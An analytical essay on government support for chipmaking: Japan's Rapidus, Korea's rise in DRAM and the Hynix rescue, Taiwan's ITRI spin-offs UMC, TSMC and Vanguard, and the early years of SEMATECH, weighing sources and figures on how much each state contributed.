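Japan's current attempt is much larger than the VLSI project. In 2022 eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, set up Rapidus, a foundry that plans to make 2-nanometre logic chips in Hokkaido. Its technology partner is IBM, whose plans had alarmed Japan in 1975. *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026) reports that Japanese firms now have less than 10% of the world chip market. Rapidus has to catch up from several generations behind, whereas the VLSI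 firms were almost level with the leaders when they started.

Rapidus is already late. On 3 December 2026 it said that some advanced chips would not enter volume production until the financial year ending March 2029 or later, according to ifeng Tech's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026). It still expects to start making others by March 2028. The delay affects chips for AI data centres, from which Rapidus had hoped for large orders. Huanqiu's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that Rapidus has to rework the design kit for these chips, the set of rules and models that customers need to design for its process. TSMC began steady 2-nanometre production for Apple in the summer of 2026.

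Rapidus blames customers who keep asking for more, but it also reportedly has trouble making SRAM, the fast memory built into logic chips. Sources quoted in Eastmoney's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) said in November that the company could not yet make working SRAM and had needed a stable version by the summer to stay on schedule. Its individual transistors work, according to Shilov (2026) in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, but combining them into memory cells is proving harder.

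None of these reports gives a yield, but SRAM is a good early sign of it because an advanced chip contains hundreds of millions of SRAM cells. If one cell in 100 million failed at random, about 37% of chips with 100 million cells would have no faulty cell, but only 5% of chips with 300 million would. Designers add spare cells to replace faulty ones, but this helps only when failures are rare. Huanqiu reports that yields will take time to improve even after volume production starts.

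Customers are cautious too. In July, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported 60 potential customers, none of which had committed to large orders. In October, Rapidus announced 17 partners to help customers design chips, but these partners are not buyers. One executive told Okasaka and Nussey that a firm that left TSMC for Rapidus might not be able to go back. Rapidus's best hope may be customers whose orders are too small to get priority at TSMC. An analyst quoted in the same article estimates that about 20% of the market is outside TSMC's reach, and Samsung and Intel want that share as well.

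The government has allocated more than ¥2 trillion to Rapidus, according to Eastmoney. Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) puts the company's share capital at about ¥425 billion in June, including ¥250 billion from a government agency and ¥168 billion from 32 companies, one of which is the state-owned Development Bank of Japan. Even if all of the remaining ¥175 billion counts as private, private investors have supplied about 8% of the total, whereas the firms in the VLSI project paid 60%.

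The VLSI firms also made chips for their own computers, so they had reason to care whether the research was useful. Most of Rapidus's shareholders have risked little, and the company does not plan to go public until around the year ending March 2032. A government official told Okasaka and Nussey that the result would not be clear for ten years, by which time "no one will be able to take responsibility".

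## How much of Korea's rise in memory chips was the state's doing?

Korea's memory makers started without a consortium like Japan's. Samsung decided to make DRAMs in February 1983, lost money on them for about four years, and led the world in memory chips by 1993. By 1996 Korean firms held about 40% of the world DRAM market, level with Japan (Mushkudiani, 2000, *The Korean Semiconductor Industry*). The state helped with cheap credit, protected markets and research projects, but most of that help came either years before Samsung's decision or after the company had working chips.

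### Assembly work and a public institute

Chip work in Korea began in the mid-1960s with American firms looking for cheap labour. Fairchild wanted full ownership of its plant and the right to sell in Korea. Korean law did not allow this, but the Economic Planning Board agreed because it hoped other firms would follow, and Motorola and Toshiba were among those that did. Workers assembled imported parts, and the firms exported nearly everything. *The Shifting Role of the State in South Korea's Industrial and Technological Development* (Kang, 2011) calls the business an enclave, with no links to Korean suppliers or customers.

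The government passed a law in 1969 to promote electronics, built an industrial estate at Gumi with its own infrastructure, and opened a tax-free export zone at Masan. It also promised a promotion fund but did not set it up until 1979. When Samsung tried to enter electronics in 1969, all 59 members of the industry's association objected. Officials let Samsung in, but until 1971 they made it export its entire output and limited what it could make. At this stage, then, the state was restraining a firm that was already eager to make electronics.

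The state's most direct attempt to learn chipmaking was the Korea Institute of Electronics Technology (KIET), founded in December 1976. The World Bank helped pay for it, and Sooyeon Kim (2021), in *The effect of GRI and ODA in Korean Electronics Industry Development*, credits it with training engineers and recruiting Korean experts from abroad. In 1982 KIET licensed technology from an American company, VTI, to make a 32K ROM, a chip whose contents the maker fixes permanently. According to *Laying the Foundation to become a Semiconductor Powerhouse*, an account by ETRI, which later absorbed KIET, the yield (the share of chips that worked) rose from 8% at first to an average of 44% in April 1983, enough to cut the cost of a working chip by more than four-fifths. The engineers changed from a wet process to a dry one and found that poor cleaning was ruining many of the chips.

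KIET did not supply the technology for DRAMs, however. S. Ran Kim's *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics of the Korean Semiconductor Industry* (1997) cites the electronics industry association's view that KIET's staff and research were weaker than those of the private firms. The association represented those firms, so it may have understated the institute's abilities. KIET's main contribution was probably the engineers it trained, but neither Kim says how many of them later joined the chaebol.

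### Samsung's entry

In 1983 wafer processing made up only 4.3% of Korean chip production, and almost all the rest was assembly. Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, had been looking for a new business since the oil crises of the 1970s, and Samsung's electronics factories often waited for late deliveries of Japanese chips. In S. Ran Kim's account, Samsung's managers first considered SRAM, but its market was too small. They chose DRAMs because the design was fairly simple, so a firm that was good at manufacturing could compete, and because the Japanese had just shown that a latecomer could win.

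Samsung licensed designs for 64K and 256K DRAMs from Micron. It then set up a subsidiary in Silicon Valley, where it could hire US-trained Korean engineers. According to Dataquest's *Korean Semiconductor Industry Analysis* (1986), staff there developed products and debugged processes on a small pilot line, then sent both to Korea for volume production. In Korea, Samsung formed teams of planners, engineers and production workers to trace the causes of low yields. It had a working 64K chip by November 1983 and began exporting the following autumn.

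Two other chaebol made different choices under the same government policy. Hyundai, which had never made electronics, chose SRAMs to avoid competing with the Japanese. The chips were harder to make, and design faults kept yields low. In 1985 Hyundai switched to DRAMs with designs from a small American company, but fewer than 30% of its 256K chips worked. It learned the process by making 256K chips for Texas Instruments, and first made a profit in 1988. Goldstar kept to a mix of products and moved into DRAMs only in 1989, after it had seen Samsung's profits. By then it had lost about six years. Since the firms faced the same policy, it can hardly explain the differences between them.

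### Who paid for the losses?

DRAM prices collapsed just as Samsung's first chips reached the market. Kim reports that the price of a 64K chip fell from about $3 in mid-1984 to $0.30 a year later. Kang reports a fall from $4 to $0.80 by April 1985, when each chip cost Samsung $1.70 to make. The prices may come from different months or buyers, but either way Samsung was losing around a dollar on every chip.

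By the end of 1986, Samsung's accumulated losses had reached about 200 billion won (roughly $230 million at that year's exchange rate). Low prices explain only part of the losses. At a loss of $1 a chip, Samsung would have had to sell 230 million chips to lose that much, far more than its first memory plant could have made by then. Much of the rest probably came from building plants and developing chips, since Samsung's chip investment in 1984 and 1985 was three times its chip sales.

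Samsung survived because a chaebol, like the large Japanese firms, can move money between its businesses. Profits from Samsung Electronics and from the group's telecommunications business covered the chip losses. Hyundai's chairman allowed for up to five years of losses, and the company's chip business sold nothing in its first two years.

Some of the money that kept Samsung going came indirectly from the state and would not have appeared in any chip budget. According to Dataquest, the government let only Samsung and Goldstar supply the digital telephone exchanges for Korea's cities. Samsung's telecommunications business was one of the two Samsung businesses that paid for the chips, so Korean telephone users probably bore part of the loss.

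The chaebol mostly risked borrowed money, although the usual account is that they risked their own capital. Dataquest reports that Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai invested close to $1 billion in chips from the beginning of 1983, and that more than 90% of it came from external debt. Kang reproduces figures, some of them estimates, for one unnamed chip firm that contributed a larger share itself. It invested 543 billion won between 1983 and 1988, raising 59% abroad, 15% from outside sources in Korea and 25% internally. These numbers include a correction to the 1985 figure, a misprint that does not fit that year's total. If DRAMs had failed, the other businesses in the firm's group would have had to repay the loans. Lenders may also have assumed that the government would not let such a large group go bankrupt.

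The state had helped the chaebol reach that size. In the late 1970s it promoted heavy industries such as steel and petrochemicals, and about 60% of the big banks' lending went to policy loans. These loans had interest rates below inflation, and borrowers had to export. By the early 1980s the ten largest chaebol accounted for about a fifth of Korean industrial production. Electronics was one of the favoured sectors, but Mushkudiani finds that little of the money went to chips.

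Direct help in the worst years was small. Dataquest reports a 1983 government plan to lend the chip industry $346 million by 1987 and give it tax breaks, and calls the industry heavily supported. Kim, writing a decade later, concludes that the chaebol received no meaningful direct help between 1983 and 1986. Dataquest was describing a plan, so the two accounts can both be right. Even if the government had lent it all at once, at five percentage points below the market rate, the subsidy would have been about $17 million a year. The four chaebol then making chips, including Daewoo, invested $586 million in 1984 alone.

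Officials were also afraid of American trade complaints. They persuaded Samsung to wait a year before announcing its 256K DRAM.

### The 4M DRAM project

Korea's chip firms asked the government for a joint research project in October 1985, with Japan's VLSI project as their model. In January 1986 Texas Instruments sued Samsung and several Japanese companies for infringing its DRAM patents. The Japanese firms countersued with their own patents and settled by exchanging licences, but Samsung had no patents to trade and lost in court. *The Case Study on Joint R&D of 4M DRAM Technology in Korea* (Joo, 2019) treats the lawsuit as the direct trigger for the project, but the firms had already asked for it. The lawsuit probably made it easier for officials to agree.

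Two ministries drew up rival plans. The science ministry wanted the project run by the public institute, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), which by then included KIET. The trade ministry wanted the firms' own research association to run it, arguing that the institute had no experience with chips of this size. The trade ministry stepped back, partly because the United States already regarded it as a source of unfair subsidies. The project's official title mentioned only very dense chips, because naming a product that three companies sold might have started a trade dispute.

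ETRI coordinated the work from October 1986 to March 1989. The plan was to develop the main techniques in the first year, a working 4M chip in the second, and a chip with 0.8-micron lines and a 20% yield in the third. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai paid about $47 million, and the science ministry and the state telephone company paid about $50 million.

The firms did most of the research separately, each in its own laboratory. Samsung had already started on its own 4M chip and joined the project for the money. It would not share what it knew, and the firms distrusted one another. The government used this rivalry by giving more subsidised credit to firms that did well and withholding funding for the next project from firms that missed their targets.

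ETRI's *Jump to becoming the World's Greatest Semiconductor Superpower* attributes the project's success to this mixture of competition and exchange. Some exchange did take place. Joo describes technology meetings and a division of research tasks from the second year. The committee that judged each firm's progress included engineers from its two rivals, so Goldstar and Hyundai could see what Samsung had achieved. Kim thinks this was the project's most useful feature, which is plausible because the two followers had the most to learn.

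The firms had a working 4M chip by February 1988, ahead of schedule. Officials at the science ministry told Kim that Samsung could have developed it without the project, though the project saved time. Kang's dates for the first chips in the world and in Korea also support this.

| DRAM | Development, world | Development, Korea | Volume production, world | Volume production, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
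| 64K | 1977 | 1983 | 1980 | 1984 |
| 256K | 1980 | 1984 | 1982 | 1985 |
| 1M | 1983 | 1986 | 1985 | 1987 |
| 4M | 1986 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
| 16M | 1987 | 1990 | 1992 | 1992 |

Korea's lag behind the leading producers in volume production shrank by one year with each generation of chip, from four years to none. It had already halved by the 1M chip, which Samsung had in prototype before the project began, and it did not shrink faster afterwards. A large effect from the project should be visible in these dates. A modest effect is still possible, because the data cover only five chips dated to the nearest year, and the last year of a lead may be the hardest to close.

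The government followed with a project for the 16M and 64M chips from 1989 to 1993, which involved about 1,400 people and 19 universities, and one for the 256M chip from 1993 to 1997. By then the chaebol were rich. People in the industry told Kim that the credit was too small to justify the paperwork and that the research no longer helped even Hyundai and Goldstar. The firms stayed because they feared the government would leave them out of a more useful project later and favour their rivals.

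### Research money or total investment?

ETRI calls the development of DRAM in its projects the cornerstone of Korea's success in chips. Goldberg and colleagues also judge that government support was critical in the industry's early years, including in Korea. Kim, however, concludes that from 1983 the firms led and the state followed. They disagree partly because they count different things. Someone who looks at research will find state funding nearly everywhere, since the state paid for 53% of all research in Korea in 1981, though its share had fallen to 22% by 1990.

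The same thing happens with the money for the 4M chip, most clearly in the science ministry's draft budget. The state would have paid three-quarters of the research costs, but plant and equipment made up most of the total. The last two rows below compare a third of the project's actual public money with the spending of Kang's unnamed firm. These figures are rough because they assume an equal split between the three firms and an exchange rate of about 800 won to the dollar.

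| What is counted | Public money | Total | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science ministry's draft, research only | 30 billion won | 40 billion won | 75% |
| Science ministry's draft, research and facilities | 30 billion won | 98 billion won | 31% |
| The project's actual funding | $50 million | $97 million | 52% |
| One firm's research, 1986–88 | 13 billion won | 101 billion won | 13% |
| One firm's total investment, 1986–88 | 13 billion won | 312 billion won | 4% |

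Total investment is a better measure than research spending for DRAMs. Samsung bought its first designs and competed on yield, which it could improve only by building and running plants. Three-quarters of the unnamed firm's spending went on plant and equipment, so a study that counts only research leaves out most of what a newcomer had to spend and could lose.

Even the 4% leaves out the cheap loans of the 1970s and the sheltered telephone market, which probably mattered much more than the joint 4M project. Without them, Korea might have had no company able to lose $230 million on memory chips and keep building. The government had not planned this. It was trying to build up steel and petrochemicals, and its own plans for chips in the 1970s had achieved little. Its support made it possible for a few business groups to take a very large risk, and Samsung decided to take it with DRAMs. A government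 that copied only the 4M project would leave out the support that probably mattered most.

### A well-timed shortage

Samsung's bet could easily have failed. The company had 1.4% of the world memory market in 1986, its losses were mounting, and Kim writes that its finances had reached a very risky point. From late 1987, the shortage that followed the 1986 US-Japan agreement sharply raised the price of 256K chips, and Samsung recovered five years of investment within about a year. Its market share reached 5.6% in 1988 and 10.2% in 1993.

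Neither Samsung nor the Korean government had any part in the agreement, so they were lucky. But only a company with a plant already running could profit from the shortage, and Samsung had one because it had kept building through the slump. If prices had stayed low until 1989, the same policy and decisions might now be an example of waste.

### The rescue of Hynix

Korea's success in DRAMs left its chip industry dependent on them. In 1993 memory made up 85% of Korean chip production but only 28% of world demand for chips, and Korea imported most of the chips it used. A slump in memory prices could therefore hurt the whole industry.

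After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the government pressed the chaebol to combine overlapping businesses. Hyundai took over the chip business of LG, formerly Goldstar, in 1999, and the merged company became Hynix. Its revenue fell from $7.7 billion in 2000 to $2.8 billion in 2002. According to Kang, its creditors lent it more money, postponed repayments and agreed to underwrite 1 trillion won of convertible bonds. In October 2001 they exchanged 3 trillion won of loans for shares. That was about $2.3 billion, more than forty times the public money in the 4M project.

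Micron complained that the creditors' rescue of Hynix was a state subsidy. The American government agreed that Korean officials had been behind the rescue, and in 2003 put a 44.29% duty on Hynix's DRAMs. Korea replied that the creditors had made their own commercial decisions. The World Trade Organization ruled against the duty in 2005, then upheld it on appeal. If the American view is right, the Korean state took a far larger risk in rescuing Hynix than it had in helping to start three memory makers.

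SK Group bought Hynix in 2012 despite worries that it was paying too much, as Moon (2022) recalls in *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*. By 2025 SK Hynix was the largest supplier of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of DRAM that feed data to AI accelerators, and early that year it overtook Samsung in total DRAM revenue. The company has clearly survived, but the creditors who rescued it in 2001 could not have foreseen the demand for AI. Japan rescued Elpida in much the same hope that memory prices would recover, and that rescue failed.

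## How did a public laboratory in Taiwan produce UMC and TSMC?

In the early 1970s Taiwan had no company like Samsung or Hitachi that could cover years of chip losses with profits from other businesses. Most of its firms were small, and its electronics factories assembled imported parts for foreign companies. The government therefore built the first chip plant inside a public laboratory, which spun off UMC in 1980 and TSMC in 1987. In 1994 the laboratory spun off a memory maker, Vanguard, which did much worse.

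### An old process from RCA

The economics ministry founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 by merging three laboratories that worked on chemicals, metals and mining. ITRI had a staff of 400, ten of whom had doctorates, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. It stood outside the civil service, so it did not have to follow official pay scales, and most of its income came from ministry contracts.

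Taiwan's chip plan came out of a breakfast in a Taipei noodle shop in 1974. Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer who had worked at the American electronics company RCA, proposed importing a complete manufacturing process, and the economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, agreed to spend $10 million. According to Huang's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan during the 1970s*, some officials and overseas engineers objected that a government should create good conditions for innovation rather than make and sell chips itself.

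The government approached 14 American companies, and RCA offered the best terms. DIGITIMES gives the licence fee as $3.5 million. RCA's process drew lines 7 microns wide, when American technology had already reached 3 microns. Chang and Hsu (1998), in *The Development Strategies for Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry*, explain that the old process suited beginners because it came with full documentation, experienced technicians and working machines. RCA also already sold products made with it, so the Taiwanese could learn about design and marketing too. The process was a type called CMOS, which suited electronic watches because its chips use little power. But Chang and Hsu add that no American firm would transfer anything newer, so choosing the old process took less foresight than it now appears.

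The contract nearly failed over purchasing rules. Robert Tsao, who worked on the transfer and later ran UMC, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011) that RCA would guarantee the yield only if ITRI bought the same machines RCA used, but Taiwanese law required open bidding for large purchases. Tsao got round the law by buying through a state agency's New York office, and investigators then spent almost a year on his case.

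ITRI sent more than 30 engineers to RCA in 1976. Separate groups studied chip design in New Jersey, manufacturing in Ohio, quality checks in California and equipment in Florida. Back in Taiwan, they started up a pilot plant in late 1977, and within six months its yield was 70%, against 50% in RCA's own factories. At those yields, the pilot plant had to process 29% fewer chips than RCA for each one that worked.

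Tsao explains the yield by noting that the pilot plant had new machines, RCA had set a low target, and ITRI had assigned engineers with Princeton doctorates to work that hardly needed them. A new plant with such staff ought to beat an older factory, so the yield is weak evidence that Taiwan already made chips better than America did. The yield did show that the plant could run as a business, and in 1978 the plant made more than a million chips, mostly for watches.

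### UMC and the telephone boom

ITRI wanted a private company to take over the process, but no private investor would. The government put up the first money for UMC and did "some arm-twisting" to get banks to add theirs, TSMC vice-president Genda Hu recalled in a talk published in the National Research Council's *The Taiwanese Approach* (2003). UMC gave the state 15% of its shares as payment for the technology.

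ITRI probably kept the pilot plant, although Asterisk reports that it gave the plant to UMC. Tsao says that ITRI kept it and competed with UMC for orders. Huang describes the same rivalry, and Hu remembers ITRI helping UMC build its own fab.

UMC was far behind from the start. *Technology Transfer in Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry, 1974-1983* (Wang, 2003) reports that ITRI needed three years to absorb RCA's process and three more to pass it on, by which time the leading firms had reached 1.5 microns. UMC therefore made cheap chips for watches, musical greeting cards and telephones. In 1983 Taiwan's telephone exports jumped from 4 million sets to 24 million, and American and Japanese suppliers could not deliver enough dialling chips. UMC earned NT$7 that year on every share with a face value of NT$10. Then exports fell back to 6 million, and by Tsao's account the fab stood idle for nearly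 half a year.

From 1985, UMC paid part of its employees' bonuses in shares. Other Taiwanese companies copied the scheme, which let them recruit engineers from American firms without matching American salaries. The government never tried to run UMC and eventually sold its whole stake.

### How TSMC found its investors

Several people had the idea of a foundry before TSMC existed. Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, lectured on it at ITRI in 1980. Tsao says he proposed one to the ministry in 1984, after the telephone slump had taught him the danger of relying on one product. Officials sent him to New York to consult Morris Chang, who had run the worldwide chip business of Texas Instruments. According to Tsao, Chang told the government that the plan would not work and that only DRAMs could prosper in Taiwan. Tsao competed with Chang for decades afterwards, so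 his account calls for some caution.

Chang became president of ITRI in August 1985. Three small chip-design companies were asking the government to pay for fabs, and ITRI was already building a second pilot plant for finer, 2-micron chips. Chang proposed using that plant as a foundry for all three companies and for customers abroad. According to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), he reasoned that ITRI designed chips poorly, had no sales force and was about three years behind the leaders in manufacturing, but had excellent yields.

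The chip industry was in a slump, and Intel, Texas Instruments and Motorola declined to invest in TSMC. Chang approached more than a dozen companies, and only the Dutch electronics group Philips agreed. Philips wanted half the company in exchange for its technology. ITRI's negotiators showed that their engineers had already mastered part of that technology, and Philips settled for about 27.5%, paid in cash. The government kept its share just below half, at 48.3%, so that TSMC would be a private company. About a dozen Taiwanese investors, reassured by Philips's involvement, bought the rest.

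Caixin gives TSMC's starting capital as $145 million, but Chang put it at $220 million in the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang in conversation with Jen-Hsun Huang* (2007). Chang's figure fits better with Bown and Wang's estimate that the state contributed $100 million, because the state's 48.3% share would have been about $106 million, compared with $70 million under Caixin's figure.

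About 150 engineers and technicians moved from ITRI to TSMC, which rented the new pilot plant. Tsao says that the plant had cost $100 million and that TSMC's rent was only $2 million, apparently a year. ITRI also paid TSMC $7 million, labelled as research, which was enough to cover the rent for three and a half years. If the plant lost a tenth of its value each year and the interest rate was 5%, free use for three and a half years was worth about $50 million. The true figure may be smaller, since Tsao was complaining that the state had favoured his rival. Chang and Hsu put the cost of ITRI's whole chip programme for 1983–88 at NT$245 million, roughly $7 million, but that seems far too little to equip a working fab.

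Despite this help, TSMC's survival was uncertain at first, and Chang called its first four years "touch and go". In 1988 Intel ordered microcontrollers (small processors that run other devices), which other large companies took as proof of TSMC's quality. Sales grew quickly in the 1990s with the rise of American companies that designed chips but owned no fabs, and revenue passed $1 billion in 1995.

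When TSMC sold shares to the public in Taiwan in 1994, the market valued it at $4 billion. A 48% stake was worth $1.9 billion, up from roughly $100 million seven years earlier. Few public investments do so well, and this one would have passed the net-benefit test even with the cheap rent added to its cost.

### Why a foundry suited Taiwan

A chipmaker with its own products has to guess what people will buy, design it and persuade them to choose its brand. ITRI's engineers were bad at all three. A foundry leaves these tasks to its customers, who can be anywhere, so it does not need a large home market. Tsao complains that TSMC's first general manager, an American, preferred big foreign clients to the local design firms that the government had meant the plant to serve. This was probably good for taxpayers, since foreign clients would not accept bad chips out of patriotism.

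Pooling many customers' orders also keeps a fab busy. Tsao compares a fab to a hotel that breaks even when 60% full and then makes 80 cents of profit on each further dollar of sales. On Tsao's figures, a fab that could sell $100 million of chips a year at full capacity would earn $24 million when 90% full and lose $16 million when 40% full. If one customer's orders typically vary by 40% from year to year, the combined orders of sixteen such customers, equal in size and varying independently, will typically vary by only 10% (40% divided by the square root of 16). Pooling helps less in a general slump, when customers all cut their orders together.

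UMC's experience shows why it mattered that TSMC sold no chips of its own. UMC also wanted to make chips for others, but design firms did not want to give their plans to a company that sold competing products. AmCham Taiwan's *Inside Taiwan's First Semiconductor Company* reports that UMC became a pure foundry only in 1995, eight years after TSMC, to avoid competing with its customers. Tsao blames this delay for UMC's much smaller market share, because customers rarely leave a foundry they know. By 2025 TSMC had 70% of the world foundry market, and UMC ranked fourth.

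Foundries also helped local chip designers, few of which could have paid for a fab. Taiwan had 56 design firms by 1990 and 127 a decade later. ITRI supplied many of the industry's people. Taiwanese men could work there for at least four years to fulfil their military service, which brought in some 400 good graduates a year, and the institute wanted 15% of its staff to leave each year. By the late 1990s about 40% of the managers in the neighbouring Hsinchu Science Park had worked at ITRI. This supply of trained people may have been its most valuable subsidy, though it would not appear in any company's accounts.

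### The submicron project and Vanguard

By 1990 Taiwan's firms had reached 1 micron, but firms in Japan and America were developing finer processes. Taiwan's computer makers also bought most of their memory from Japan and Korea, whose own computer makers competed with them. The government asked ITRI to develop a 0.5-micron process on 8-inch wafers, and chose a 16M DRAM and a 4M SRAM as test products. The budget reached NT$7 billion (about $270 million).

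ITRI invited chipmakers to pay one-ninth of the budget each. Six showed interest, but many backed out when the project began, because the cost and risk were high and each firm would have to share the results with its rivals. The government paid for everything, expecting firms to join once the risk had fallen. In 1992 TSMC and UMC joined for NT$129 million each, about a fifth of the original price, and others followed. The engineers had a working 16M DRAM in April 1993, and TSMC and UMC used the results in their own 0.6-micron processes. The project succeeded technically, though mostly at public expense.

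Private firms objected more strongly when ITRI looked like a competitor. UMC's chairman argued that the project was unfair because the state would subsidise the next spin-off, a complaint that Asterisk finds ironic because UMC was itself an ITRI spin-off. The complaint was still reasonable, since there was no private chipmaker to harm when ITRI spun off UMC, but there were eight by 1990. In 1993 the ministry cancelled ITRI's guaranteed annual budget, and in 1994 the legislature halved its funding, according to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*. Planners had also lost some of their protection from politics when one party's monopoly on power ended in 1990.

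ITRI nevertheless spun off the submicron laboratory as Vanguard in 1994, after an open call for partners. Thirteen companies led by TSMC joined, 330 people moved to the new company, and the state took 32% of the shares in return for the plant and technology. Hu boasted that the government had put about $100 million into the DRAM work and that the state's shares were worth $400 million two years later. The gain was about 50% when measured against the whole NT$7 billion budget, and the state could realize it only by selling its shares.

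Vanguard could not hold its place in the memory market. In 2000 it announced that it would become a foundry, and it stopped making DRAMs in 2004. Its engineers and plant were still useful, but not for the product the government had chosen.

### The memory makers' losses

Hu credits Vanguard's early success with encouraging four or five new private DRAM companies, and Chang and Hsu counted NT$231 billion of planned or finished 8-inch fabs, many of them for memory. By the early 2000s Taiwan made over 20% of the world's DRAMs, second only to Korea. But three or four firms shared that output, and the largest had at most 7% of world capacity, too little to pay for its own technology. In *The memory industry (3)*, Lin, a former vice-president of the memory maker ProMOS, explains that most firms got their processes from foreign partners and paid with part of their factories' output. A single firm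 with the whole 20% could have spread the cost of a new process over about three times as many chips as the largest firm could.

The memory makers tried to pool their research using engineers from ITRI. Lin says other chip companies blocked the plan, while Hu blames uncertainty after a new party took power in 2000. Either way, Taiwan's firms stayed dependent on partners who were also their competitors.

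In the slump that began in 2007, the industry lost about $5.3 billion on $15 billion of sales in two years, or 35 cents for every dollar of chips sold, according to the Denali Blog's *Taiwan Memory Company (TMC), Part III* (2009). That source is a software vendor's blog, but nobody disputed that the industry was in deep trouble. The economics minister said there was no excuse for not saving it, according to CENS's *Taiwan Government to Lead DRAM Consolidation Plan*, and officials helped ProMOS and Powerchip persuade creditors to extend their loans.

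IEEE Spectrum's *Bailouts for Memory Makers* reported a plan to offer the memory makers NT$200 billion (US$6 billion). In March 2009 the government announced a smaller, stricter plan. Instead of simply giving capital to the existing firms, it would invest up to NT$30 billion in a new company, Taiwan Memory, that would buy technology from Elpida or Micron, according to Taiwan Today. In July, under pressure from the press, officials changed the plan to let any DRAM maker apply, according to Chen and Tien's *Taiwan DRAM industry in 2009*. Lawmakers then refused to fund the new company, and memory prices had begun to recover by then, so the minister gave up the investment.

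Computerworld's *Taiwan dumps memory chip rescue plan* reports that the plan had included buying 10% of Elpida. Since Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, the legislature probably saved taxpayers from a bad loss. But Lin regrets the collapse of Taiwan's memory industry because, without Taiwanese rivals, Korean firms earned profits that they could spend on foundries competing with Taiwan's.

The state had supported memory much as it supported foundry work, with a public laboratory, a spin-off and a minority stake, but the markets were different. TSMC was the first pure foundry, so it did not have to catch up with more experienced rivals. The DRAM firms had to compete with Korean and Japanese producers that already had the experience, volume and technology. Because DRAM is a commodity, pooling many customers' orders did not protect these firms when the price fell.

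### Was it policy or Morris Chang?

Patrick Windham, the American consultant who introduced Hu's talk, gave Taiwan's entrepreneurs most of the credit. There is a good case for this. Chang pushed the foundry plan through despite resistance inside the government, and brought in managers with American experience. Unlike some competitors, he refused to sell customers fixed shares of a fab's capacity, because a fast-growing client would soon outgrow its share. TSMC built most of its technical lead long after its years of cheap rent. Chang raised research spending in 1997 to catch up with the leaders, and in 2010, after the financial crisis, he more than doubled investment to $5.9 billion.

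Yet Chang could not have started TSMC with private money. Despite his impressive career and his plan, only Philips agreed to invest out of a dozen potential investors. The state had hired him, paid for the plant and trained the staff. Winbond, a chipmaker formed nine months after TSMC, needed no government money, but most of its people came from ITRI and its investors had hesitated until TSMC was founded. TSMC needed both government policy and Chang in 1987, so it would be a mistake to divide the credit between them by percentage.

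It is harder to say what would have happened if somebody else had run ITRI. Mead's lecture and Tsao's plan suggest that Taiwan might have got a foundry anyway, perhaps an earlier one if Tsao's story about the 1984 letter is true. But the government might equally have paid for three small fabs or gone into DRAMs several years sooner.

Vanguard is the closest thing to a test of whether good officials and a great entrepreneur were enough. It came out of the same laboratory, the state again held a minority stake, and TSMC, with Chang as its chairman, led the private investors, but Vanguard did not last in DRAM. The comparison isn't perfect, because Vanguard started seven years after TSMC, when local firms resented ITRI and a fab cost more. Still, the government had picked DRAM because Taiwan's computer makers needed it, which was a good reason to want a local supplier but did not show that one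 could match Korean costs.

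## Did SEMATECH revive the American chip industry?

Unlike Taiwan, the United States had experienced chipmakers in the mid-1980s, but they were losing customers to Japan, which became the largest producer of chips in 1985. In 1987 a Defense Department advisory panel warned that American weapons were coming to depend on foreign suppliers. That August fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and Motorola, formed SEMATECH, a research consortium inspired by Japan's VLSI project. By 1994 American chipmakers were ahead of Japan again, and many people in the industry give SEMATECH part of the credit.

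### From a shared fab to better tools

Only American-owned companies could join SEMATECH. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, but no less than $1 million and no more than $15 million a year. A company with sales of $40 million paid 2.5%, and one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. The Defense Department matched these dues with up to $100 million a year through its research agency, DARPA. SEMATECH ran a fab in Austin, Texas, but could not sell chips. Engineers on loan from the members made up more than half of the fab's technical staff.

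SEMATECH first planned to show that it could make 4M DRAMs with 0.8-micron lines in volume in 1989, start on 0.5 microns in 1990, and then lead the world, according to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989). GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that the consortium initially planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, building and running the fab.

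In 1989 an internal SEMATECH study found that members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced fabs from American suppliers, too little to keep the American toolmaking industry healthy. SEMATECH began paying toolmakers to improve their machines and develop new ones. These projects cost under $30 million in 1989 and about $130 million in 1991, roughly half of its budget. By 1992 SEMATECH's fab in Austin was running at only about 60% of capacity, and GAO thought that SEMATECH might have built a cheaper fab if it had studied the suppliers carefully in 1987.

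Some of the money went to firms that could not be saved. SEMATECH invested $75 million in GCA, an American maker of steppers, the machines in which Nikon and Canon had become world leaders after the VLSI project. GCA closed anyway, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a generally sympathetic history from the Washington think tank CSIS.

SEMATECH also lost three members over its new direction. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had drifted from developing processes for advanced chips towards giving cash to equipment companies. Their dues also bought less than before. At first, a toolmaker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Toolmakers and non-members objected strongly, and in 1991 SEMATECH dropped the rule, leaving members only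 the right to order first. Non-members could then buy the same machine several months after members, without paying dues.

Few smaller chipmakers had joined SEMATECH. GAO interviewed executives of ten non-members, and most said they could not afford the minimum dues. The ten companies had gained little from SEMATECH's research, although five of them thought it was making the American industry more competitive.

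### Commitment or sharing?

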